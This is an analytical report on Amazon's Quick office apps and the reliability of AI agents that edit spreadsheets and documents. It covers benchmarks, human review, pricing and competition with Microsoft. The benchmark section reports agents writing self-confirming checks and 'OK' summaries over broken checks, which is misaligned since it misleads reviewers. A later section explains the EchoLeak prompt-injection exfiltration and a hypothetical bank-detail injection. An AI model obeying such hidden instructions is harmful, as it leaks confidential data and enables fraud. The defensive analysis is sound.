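Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures. Better calculation software won't prevent these mistakes. Quick Sheets could recalculate every formula correctly and still show a payroll twice as high as it should be.

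The agents' own checks didn't help much either. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, a check that an average always passes. In dozens of other workbooks, a summary cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it were broken.

When the same models ran in Excel add-ins instead of their developers' own apps, they produced workbooks that were harder to audit, but the accuracy of the numbers hardly changed. This gives slight support to AWS's argument for a new editor, almost all of it on readability rather than accuracy.

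Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) in October with 76.67%, far above the 16% pass rate. The tasks are similar, since agents build the kind of models that junior bankers make, and each would take an expert at least five hours. The gap is mostly due to scoring. Vals AI gives credit for each correct part, so a workbook with one serious error can still score well.

The breakdown shows how such errors spread. When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but 64% of the checks on numbers, because a correct formula gives a wrong result if it uses a wrong value from another cell. It scored 87% on summaries of company data, where an error tends not to affect other cells, and 70% on models of debt-funded takeovers, which are long chains of linked calculations. A sales forecast built from a few independent tables is therefore a safer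 job for an agent than a company valuation.

Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and cost about $16 per task. Even if a person then spends two hours checking and correcting the workbook, the company could save time, provided they find the errors.

### Changing a file without damaging it

Office workers more often change an existing file than build a new one. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested this with 170 edits to Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. An agent had to make every requested change, carry it through to whatever depended on it, and leave the rest alone. The results for three products were:

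| Tasks | Codex | WorkBuddy | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks, with one change in one file | 84% | 86% | 58% |
| 70 medium tasks, some with linked files | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| 50 hard tasks, each with a workbook, a presentation and a document | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Codex, running a model labeled gpt-6-sol, made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. Content is sometimes hidden for a reason. When Barclays was buying parts of the bankrupt bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, a junior lawyer reformatted a spreadsheet overnight, and hidden rows reappeared, adding 179 unwanted contracts to the purchase list.

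The medium tasks produced errors that a reviewer could easily miss. WorkBuddy reportedly replaced an averaging formula with the correct current value, so the cell would no longer update. In another file, it changed the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more but left a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late marked as on time. In a contract, it wrote in the new payment deadline but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

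The hard tasks most closely match AWS's demonstration, in which one customer's renewal affects a slide, a forecast and a document. The zeros probably exaggerate the agents' failures. Codex delivered usable files in 49 of the 50 tasks and earned about half the available points on average. It failed the check for unwanted changes to document text in all 49, so that check may be too strict. The sample answers passed every check, which shows that the tasks are possible, but Wu and Wu acknowledge that their software may reject some acceptable edits and that nobody has yet compared its results with independent human judgments. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to give an agent a three-file update and not check the work.

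*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a slightly older test with better checks, scored agents on 210 tasks with spreadsheets, documents, presentations and PDFs. A human auditor agreed with 95% of a sample of the automatic verdicts. GPT-5.5 passed 67% of the tasks when it could write and run its own code in Codex, but 14% when it had a fixed set of document commands. AWS seems to have chosen the better approach, at least in its Word extension, where the AI writes code to make its edits.

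Jiang and colleagues also report that some agents lost track of the whole file during a long task, some accepted a result that merely looked right, and some damaged the file's structure, for instance by turning a table into plain text. Agents did worst on long Excel tasks, with success rates close to zero.

Slides have fewer hidden dependencies than spreadsheets, but an agent can still overwrite someone's work. *EditPPT* (2026), a study of slide-editing agents, recommends keeping the original file, recording every edit and asking before overwriting anything. Tracked edits in Quick Docs should meet most of these recommendations. AWS has given less detail about how tracked edits will work on slides, where a moved picture is harder to show than a deleted word.

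### Work judged by professionals

OpenAI released the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a presentation or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared an AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, matched or beat the human version in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which is now an old model.

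These scores are far higher than 16%, partly because the graders chose the version they preferred. An expert can prefer a clear, well-designed report with an error to a dull one without any, especially if the error is hard to find. The tasks also came with the necessary files and a full explanation, whereas an agent in Quick has to find the right email first.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests more of that searching by giving agents 50 professional tax assignments, with 1,789 files in total, and requiring them to notice issues that the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, but only 10.8% of its attempts met at least 95% of the scoring criteria. Few employers would demand 95% from a first draft, but a tax return that an accountant is about to file must meet a higher standard.

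The same generation of models can look excellent or poor depending on whether a test measures good drafts or finished work. AWS mostly describes using agents for drafts that a person then approves, and on current evidence they are much better suited to this than to producing finished work.

### Human errors and human review

People often make spreadsheet errors too, so human accuracy is a weak standard for judging AI agents. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii reviewed decades of spreadsheet research and reported in 2008 that careful audits had found errors in nearly 90% of working spreadsheets. Stephen Powell and colleagues at Dartmouth College audited 50 spreadsheets from real organizations and found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cells with formulas, which amounts to about 10 to 20 wrong formulas in a workbook with 1,000.

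Poeltl and colleagues didn't have people build the same 101 workbooks, so their results don't show whether agents do worse than people. Many workbooks built by people would presumably have failed too. But someone who receives a workbook from an agent has to work out the decisions behind it from the formulas, whereas a person who built it would remember at least some of them.

Tracked edits protect a file only if someone checks them properly, and people are not especially good at this. In one of Panko's experiments, students working alone found 63% of the errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. The students knew there were errors to find, whereas an employee reviewing an agent's edits doesn't know whether there are any.

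People may check even less carefully when the work comes from a capable AI. In a 2023 experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School and other institutions with the Boston Consulting Group, consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Both groups had the spreadsheet and notes, so the consultants with AI could have caught its mistake. Today's models would probably solve that task, but the consultants' failure to catch the AI's mistake is the more lasting result, and the problem may get worse as errors become rarer and people stop expecting them.

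Programmers have more experience reviewing AI's work than office workers do, but ITPro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* cites research suggesting that half of software developers don't check AI-written code. Software teams also have automated tests that catch some of the errors people miss, while most contracts and budgets have no similar checks.

A second AI could do some of the checking. Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the workbooks and compared its verdicts on 12 of them with experts' verdicts. The model missed 11% of the rule violations that the experts found, which is better than Panko's students did. But it had a detailed list of what to look for, and the tasks came with correct answers, neither of which a finance team would have for next year's budget.

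### Many edits to the same file

A shared document may go through dozens of edits, so even a low error rate adds up. Nobody has measured the rate for Quick, but suppose, for illustration, that an agent introduces a lasting error in 1% of its edits. If every edit has the same, independent chance of error, the chance of at least one error after *n* edits is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a reviewer checks each edit and catches 63% of the errors, as Panko's students did working alone, the rate of missed errors falls to 0.37% and the formula becomes 1 − 0.9963ⁿ.

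| Number of edits | Chance of at least one error without review | Chance with review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |

Review helps a lot, but after 100 edits almost a third of the files would still contain an error. The calculation counts a misplaced comma and a wrong price as equally bad. It also assumes that nobody notices an old error later, which is pessimistic for a frequently used document but probably realistic for a hidden sheet.

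In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave 19 models text files, including accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code, from 52 fields. A model made a change, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then had to reverse it. If it did both perfectly, the result matched the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each task. They did this ten times with various changes, for a total of 20 edits.

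Files edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity to the originals after two edits and 80.9 after 20. The score for GPT-5.4's files fell from 94.3 to 71.5. In a longer run with some of the models, the files were still getting worse after 100 edits. Files degraded more when they were larger or when the model also had to handle irrelevant documents. Newer models have replaced all of these models and probably do better, given the rapid improvement between generations.

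The pattern of damage may persist even as the scores change. Most rounds went almost perfectly, and about 80% of the total loss came from a few rounds in which the score dropped by at least 10 points. A reviewer who finds no errors in the first five edits therefore still knows little about whether the sixth is correct.

It can also be used to test the calculation above. Gemini had one of these large failures in the first round in 6.5% of runs. If every round carried the same independent risk, 49% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round, but only 38% did. Failures probably cluster in documents that are difficult for a model, so the simple formula would overstate the risk for an ordinary letter and understate it for a complicated ledger.

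Microsoft later played down the findings. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking, and points out that commercial products can reduce the damage with extra verification and specialized tools. Microsoft sells such a product, but the objection is reasonable because the models in the main experiment had to write out whole files again. An agent that replaces one sentence in Quick Docs has less opportunity to damage the other pages. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for editing files and running code, the results were slightly worse, though Microsoft says those tools were much simpler than the ones in real products.

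Quick Docs should also make large failures easier to notice, because a tracked edit shows when an agent has deleted half a table. In the experiment, nobody looked at the file between edits, and the stronger models tended to corrupt content rather than delete it. A changed digit in a long tracked edit is much harder to notice than a missing table.

### Time saved in ordinary offices

Errors might be acceptable if agents save enough time. The UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and the users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But the trial had no comparison group, and people find it difficult to estimate how much time they save. They may well forget, for example, the 15 minutes they spent correcting a draft that took ten seconds to generate.

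The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial with 1,000 licenses over the same period, and also watched some employees do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse, and they were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. These task results are tentative because the department observed only a few people. It found no solid evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive.

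A randomized experiment is more reliable because chance decides who gets the tool. Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research and colleagues studied more than 6,000 workers at 56 companies, some of whom received Copilot. Over six months, those who used it spent about half an hour less per week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. Only about 40% of those with access used it regularly. The researchers took the times from records of activity in Microsoft's software, which avoids guesswork but doesn't measure the quality of the documents.

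Half an hour a week is much less than 26 minutes a day. The first figure covers only email, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful with self-reported savings.

All three studies predate the version of Copilot that can edit a file by itself, so the poor result in Excel is probably out of date. Agents could save much more time than a chatbot that drafts emails. They could also shift the work to colleagues, who have to check the result. ITPro mentions an estimate that fixing careless AI output, or "workslop", takes half a day a week. A fair trial of Quick Docs would need to count the reviewer's time as well as the author's.

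### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

An outsider can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing text in a file or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the separation is less strict than the one between a program and its data.

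The best-known example in office software is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security made public in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business advice but contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions, and put information from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then request the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

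Microsoft had defended against both halves of this attack with a filter that looked for suspicious instructions in incoming text and restrictions on Copilot's links to outside websites, but the researchers got around both. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers before the announcement, so customers had nothing to install, and it said it knew of no customers who had been affected. The repair closed that route, but the model could still wrongly treat an email as a request.

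Copilot only answered a question in that attack. An attacker could do more with an agent that edits shared files. Suppose a criminal posing as a supplier sends an email with hidden text that tells any AI reading it to update the supplier's bank details. Quick might then propose the new account number in a shared payment schedule. The tracked edit would cite a real email that appears to come from the supplier, and a hurried reviewer could take the citation as confirmation. Because the citation doesn't show whether the sender is honest, the finance team would still have to call the supplier on a phone number it already had.

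An attacker could also try to steal information through a shared file. If a hidden instruction led an agent to copy confidential prices into a proposal that a customer can open, the customer could read them without anyone sending a message.

Quick's alerts add a further risk because Quick is supposed to monitor email and prepare edits unprompted. A malicious message could therefore reach the agent without the employee doing anything, whereas EchoLeak took effect only after the employee asked a question. Whether such an attack would succeed depends on filters and limits that outsiders haven't tested.

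### What AWS documents about protection in Quick

AWS has documented several protections, most of them for the existing workspace and its Word extension. They limit what a successful prompt injection attack could do, though they may not have been designed for that purpose.

| Protection | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the user's access rights | An agent can't retrieve files that the user isn't allowed to read | A senior manager can read a great deal |
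| Approval before Quick sends a message | A person can stop a suspicious email | Information can also leave through a shared file |
| Tracked edits with sources | A person can compare an edit with its source | The source may be false |
| No reading of a Word document while the extension's panel is closed | An attacker has fewer opportunities | An attack can still work when the user opens the panel and asks for something |
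| A sandbox for code in Word | AI-written code should stay within the limits Word sets | The code can still make a wrong edit in the open document |

A sandbox is a restricted space where a program can run without free access to the rest of the computer. It matters here because the Word extension uses AI to write code and then runs it in Word, according to AWS's guide. The coding agents in *DocOps* did so well because they work in a similar way, but this method makes hidden instructions in a document more dangerous, since the same AI reads the document and writes the code.

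The sandbox doesn't cover everything the extension does, because the extension can also act in other programs through connectors. An administrator who connects Quick to a customer database might therefore let it read records but not change them at first. Quick would be less useful, but an instruction hidden in a contract couldn't make it alter the database through that connector.

AWS says it doesn't use customers' data to train the language models behind Quick. This addresses a common worry about confidential files, but it wouldn't protect against a vulnerability like EchoLeak, which would have sent information straight to an attacker.

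The guide warns that the AI can "perform inaccurate actions" in a document and that users are responsible for keeping company information safe. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often Quick follows hidden instructions or makes a wrong edit. Companies in the preview could begin to test whether Quick follows hidden instructions by emailing a test account a harmless one, such as to add a particular word to a draft, and checking whether the word appears.

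## Price, first reactions and the chances that companies switch

A company that likes Quick after testing it still has to decide whether to buy it alongside Microsoft 365 or instead of it. Adding Quick can cost very little, but replacing Microsoft 365 saves less than the difference in list prices because Quick has no email service of its own.

### What a Quick subscription costs

The new apps have no separate charge, but everyone who uses them needs a Quick seat, according to StockAnalysis' *Amazon takes on Microsoft Office with AI-powered Quick apps* (2026). AWS has kept its October 2025 prices for its two main business plans, Professional and Enterprise, and now has a much cheaper one called Essentials. Each company also pays $250 a month per account.

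| Plan | Price per user per month | Agent hours per user per month | Agent time per working day | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentials | $3 | 1 (3 until 31 January 2027) | About 3 minutes | 1 GB |
| Professional | $20 | 8 | About 23 minutes | 25 GB |
| Enterprise | $40 | 18 | About 51 minutes | 50 GB |

An agent hour is AWS's unit for the time Quick's AI spends working, which AWS measures by the second. AWS doesn't charge for the time a user spends reading an old conversation or pausing to think. A task that runs several steps at once can use more than 15 minutes of agent time in 15 minutes. Time Quick spends waiting for another program, such as waiting for Salesforce to save a record, usually counts too.

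Users can choose Fast, Balanced or Smart mode. Smart reasons the most and uses up hours the fastest, though AWS doesn't publish the rates. In Vals AI's test, half an hour of work by Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $16, whereas AWS charges $3 for an extra agent hour. Quick must therefore use cheaper models for most work, or Smart mode must use up far more than one agent hour per hour of work.

AWS counts creating Word and Excel files toward the allowance, so agents' edits in Quick Docs will probably count too. "No extra charge" would then cover the editor and a limited amount of agent work. It is less clear whether customers will pay for the alerts, because Quick prepares them unprompted and AWS says it counts activity that the user initiates.

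The hourly charge makes it fairly easy to choose a plan. Once the January offer ends, an Essentials user will cost $3 per agent hour, so Essentials will be cheaper than Professional up to about 6 hours 40 minutes a month. Professional will then be cheaper than Enterprise up to about 14 hours 40 minutes. Some employees will need Enterprise anyway, because only that plan lets them build dashboards or automate long processes.

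Storage can change which plan is cheaper. AWS adds up the original size of the files that Quick indexes, including those in SharePoint, and charges $5 a month for each gigabyte above the company's total allowance. For 1,000 employees, Professional costs $17,000 a month more than Essentials, the same as 3,400 extra gigabytes. A company of that size that indexes more than 4,400 gigabytes would pay less on Professional even if its staff hardly used the agents.

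Administrators can cap spending for a user, a role or the whole company. On Essentials and Professional, nobody can exceed the allowance until an administrator sets a limit. On Enterprise, users can exceed it and run up charges unless an administrator caps their spending.

### The bill for 1,000 employees

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees on Microsoft 365 E3, a common plan for large organizations that doesn't include the full Copilot. The plan's list price has been $39 per user per month since July 2026. Quick has no mailboxes, and AWS is closing WorkMail, so a company that leaves Microsoft has to buy email, calendars and video meetings elsewhere. The last row of the table assumes $10 per user for these.

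| What the company buys | Microsoft | AWS | Other suppliers | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 only | $39,000 | – | – | $39,000 |
| E3 and Quick Essentials | $39,000 | $3,250 | – | $42,250 |
| E3 and Quick Professional | $39,000 | $20,250 | – | $59,250 |
| E3 and Copilot at $30 | $69,000 | – | – | $69,000 |
| Quick Professional instead of E3 | – | $20,250 | $10,000 | $30,250 |

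Essentials adds only about 8% to the Microsoft bill. It includes the extensions for Word and Excel, so a company could use it to find out how many employees want Quick before paying for Professional. The company could also mix the plans, and with 800 people on Essentials and 200 on Professional, its AWS bill would be $6,650.

Replacing E3 saves $8,750 a month compared with keeping it and buying no AI. But E3 also includes a Windows license and device management tools. If replacing those costs more than $8.75 per user a month, the saving disappears.

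Switching also costs money. If each employee loses two working days to training and fixing old files, at $400 a day, the company spends $800,000. Saving $8,750 a month, it would need more than seven years to recover that. A company that would otherwise pay for both E3 and Quick Professional saves $29,000 a month by dropping E3, and recovers the cost in a little over two years. Replacing E3 therefore makes much more financial sense for companies that have already decided to buy Quick, provided they can do without everything else in E3.

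Quick looks cheaper than its rivals' AI, though the products differ. The American Bazaar (2025) reported $30 per user per month for Copilot and for Google's Gemini Enterprise, and $21 for Gemini Business. These list prices are a poor guide to what a large customer will pay after negotiating.

### Why Amazon wants to sell office software

Microsoft's Azure has been catching up with AWS in percentage terms, but AWS's lead in dollars has probably grown a little. CNBC estimates that Azure's revenue has reached 72% of AWS's, up from 58% two years earlier. AWS's sales rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in nearly five years, StockAnalysis reports. If the 72% applies to that quarter, Azure brought in about $33 billion, $13 billion less than AWS. Two years earlier, when AWS had quarterly sales of about $27.5 billion, the same calculation gives a gap of $11.5 billion.

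Quick subscriptions alone won't affect this race much. If Amazon sold 4.7 million Professional seats, 1% of Microsoft's 470 million, they would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, or 0.6% of AWS's current annual sales. AWS is also already very profitable, with $45.6 billion in operating income in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and a margin of about 35%.

Amazon could also benefit indirectly. If a finance team's forecasts draw on live data in Aurora or S3, its employer has another reason to keep that data with AWS. Microsoft has long had this advantage with Office and Azure. Each percentage point in CNBC's ratio is worth about $1.8 billion a year, so even a small effect on where companies put their data could matter more to Amazon than the seats. This is an inference from Amazon's position, and the company hasn't published any evidence of such an effect.

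Agents also use a lot of computing power, which AWS sells. Amazon has a financial interest in the companies that make the models too, through its stake in Anthropic and the $50 billion that Fortune reports it invested in OpenAI in 2026.

### Running part of Quick on HP computers

AWS and HP plan to sell some of that computing differently in 2027. Quick will have native versions for selected HP computers and will use "hybrid inference". This means a small AI model on the employee's computer answers simple requests, and Quick sends harder ones to larger models in AWS's data centers.

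A small model could summarize a short email locally. Finding a customer's new contract terms and working out which files they affect would probably be done in the cloud. Neither company has published its rule for dividing the work. This matters because a small model could attempt a task too hard for it and give a poor answer without the user knowing which model was responsible.

Gagan Singh, a senior vice president at HP, says the arrangement helps organizations "control their information and reduce their token spend", according to Paul. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that an AI model processes. Local processing can save that money because the customer has already bought the computer. But Quick's business customers pay by the agent hour, and AWS hasn't said whether local work will count against their allowance. If it does, Amazon will get most of the saving.

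The benefit for confidential information is limited. A draft that exists only on the laptop could stay there, but an email or a file in Quick Docs is already in the cloud.

HP also gives Amazon a way to reach office workers who have never used AWS, because it is one of the world's largest PC makers and sells many of its PCs to businesses. Most of those PCs run Windows, however, so they will usually have Microsoft's Copilot as well as Quick.

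### The Microsoft 365 outage

Amazon announced its apps less than three weeks after a Microsoft 365 outage gave customers a good reason to consider alternatives. Email was down for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), although no messages were lost. The failure spread to Teams, stored files, Copilot and the tools that administrators use to manage employees' devices. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports of disruption at hospitals, police departments and schools. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the failure "one of the biggest outages of all time".

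Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, attributes the outage to three combined faults: a software bug that had gone unnoticed for months, a shortage of server capacity, and a containment system that failed. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft denied AI was the cause.

Nadella opened the Ignite conference a few days later with an apology, according to Kelly (2026) in *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage*. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* that Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red".

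The outage is a fair argument for having a second supplier, but a weaker one for choosing Quick. Email failed first and its loss affected people most, and Quick doesn't replace email. AWS also had a major outage in October 2025, which one of the reports in Tsai compares with Microsoft's. A company that moved everything from Microsoft to Amazon would still depend on one supplier.

Adding Quick to Microsoft 365 could increase the time a team loses to outages. Suppose each service fails for 24 hours a year, on different days. A team that needs both, because Quick reads its files from SharePoint, loses 48 hours. If the team can work in either one, it loses almost no time, provided it already keeps current copies of its important files in both. Few companies do this for ordinary documents, since they would have to maintain two copies of each.

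### Which customers Amazon could win

Amazon's best prospects are companies that already use AWS. They have a contract and staff who know the system, and much of the data they want in their spreadsheets may already be stored on AWS. Millward says AWS also has more than 140,000 partner companies that can sell and set up its products. Teams can import some of their existing Microsoft files, although complicated workbooks may not import correctly.

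The investment firm Morgan Stanley found some support for this in a survey that Millward describes. Sixty percent of companies had added a coding model while keeping the ones they had, which Morgan Stanley took as a sign that their choice of supplier is still open. This is encouraging for Quick as an extra tool but less so for Quick Docs as a replacement, because these companies did not replace their existing models, and using two AI models is far easier than using two word processors.

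Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks small businesses are more likely customers than large ones, and points to governance features, the controls a company has over its information, as an obstacle. A bank, for example, may have to keep certain documents for years, stop employees from deleting files that a court might ask for, and show who opened them. Quick's business plans already include central sign-in, role-based permissions, and controls over where data is stored. AWS has published much less about how the new apps handle document retention, deletion and access records, and a large company can't move its contracts into them without that information.

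Small businesses have fewer of these requirements and fewer old macros. They can buy the Plus plan, which costs $20 per user per month when paid annually, allows up to 300 users and has no $250 fee. A firm with ten employees would pay $200 a month for Plus, compared with $280 for Essentials. Essentials is cheaper for firms with 15 or more employees, at least if they use little agent time.

But small businesses also have less reason to look for a new office suite, because Microsoft and Google already sell them email and documents together at a low price. Amazon seems to be starting with larger customers anyway, since the Quick Docs preview requires an AWS account and the Plus plan doesn't.

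The investment bank William Blair expects adoption to take time because Microsoft and Google are so entrenched, according to Millward. Even Amazon still uses Microsoft's Outlook "and many other things", Sivasubramanian told CNBC.

Switching is also harder for a company whose clients use other software. If every user needs a Quick seat, a law firm can't send a client without one a link to a Quick Docs contract and get edits back. A free guest account would solve this. Quick already has a free plan for individuals, but AWS hasn't said whether it will include the apps. Without free access for the client, the firm would have to export the contract to Word, the step Amazon built the apps to avoid.

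### Google's record against Microsoft

Google has been trying to win Microsoft's office customers for 20 years. It released its online word processor and spreadsheet program in 2006, and in 2007 it began selling a business package with email for $50 per user per year, a fraction of what many companies paid for Office. Google's programs also let several people type in the same document at once, while most Office users were still emailing attachments to one another.

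Gartner's estimates from around 2020 gave Microsoft nearly 90% of the revenue from office suites and Google about 10%. Google had gained less than one percentage point a year on average. Revenue understates the popularity of Google's apps, since Google charged less and gave them free to schools and individuals, but it is the better measure of whether businesses will pay to switch. Google's share may have grown since then.

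Microsoft kept most of its customers partly by copying Google. It put Office online in 2010, later let several people edit a document at the same time, and sold it all by subscription with email included. Many companies that waited got most of the Google features they wanted without switching.

Amazon starts in a weaker position than Google did in 2006. Millions of people already used Gmail at home for free, and Office had nothing like Google's online editing. Amazon has no comparable email service, and Microsoft has less catching up to do this time because Copilot can already edit Word files.

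If agents take over converting old files and rewriting macros, switching will cost less than it did in 2007, so companies may switch faster this time. But the same agents would make it just as easy to leave Quick, and they aren't yet reliable enough to convert a company's financial models without careful checking.

### The 150,000 users inside Amazon

Amazon's main evidence of demand is that more than 150,000 of its employees use the technology behind Quick Docs each month. By October 2025, it had given Quick Suite to tens of thousands of employees, GeekWire reported. The two figures cover different products, but they suggest internal use of Quick has grown fast.

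Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees before the large layoffs that began in late 2025, so the figure is probably around half of its office staff. That share is impressive for a new editor, but the figure could include employees who open only one document a month because a manager shared it.

TechSpot is more skeptical, noting that Amazon employees are known for inflating their AI usage to climb an internal leaderboard. This is a good reason to distrust figures on how much AI they use, but it matters less for a count of users, because an employee who runs a hundred pointless requests is still one user. Pressure to use AI could still have raised the count by persuading reluctant employees to try the editor.

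DXC, the IT services company that uses Quick, puts similar pressure on its staff. It sets AI fluency goals and expects employees to progress from simple use to longer sessions. "It doesn't matter what you measure, you just need to keep raising the bar," Russell Jukes told Millward. An employer with that policy will report rising use of almost any AI tool it buys, whether or not the tool saves time.

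Amazon is also an unusual place to test a word processor. Its managers are famous for writing long memos instead of presentations, and meetings often begin with everyone reading one in silence, so an editor that helps people draft and comment on memos would be popular there. It would be more useful to know how many employees chose Quick Docs over Word when both were available, but Amazon hasn't released that figure.

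### The first week

Investors hardly reacted. Early in the afternoon on 30 November, Amazon's shares were up 1.1% and Microsoft's were down 0.6%, according to StockAnalysis. Both changes are normal for a single day, and Amazon had other news, including a plan to sell its AI chips directly to customers. If investors had expected Microsoft to lose many Office customers, its shares would presumably have fallen further.

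Neither Microsoft nor Google seems to have responded publicly by 5 December. They had little reason to, since hardly anyone outside Amazon could use the apps.

No detailed account from an early user of Quick Docs seems to have appeared either. Jukes comes closest, but DXC's main example is an adviser agent that it built in the existing workspace for employees to question. Morgan Stanley's survey suggests that useful results will take longer to appear than a preview lasts. It found that preparing data, setting up governance and changing established ways of working all add to the time a company needs to show a return on AI and justify spending more.
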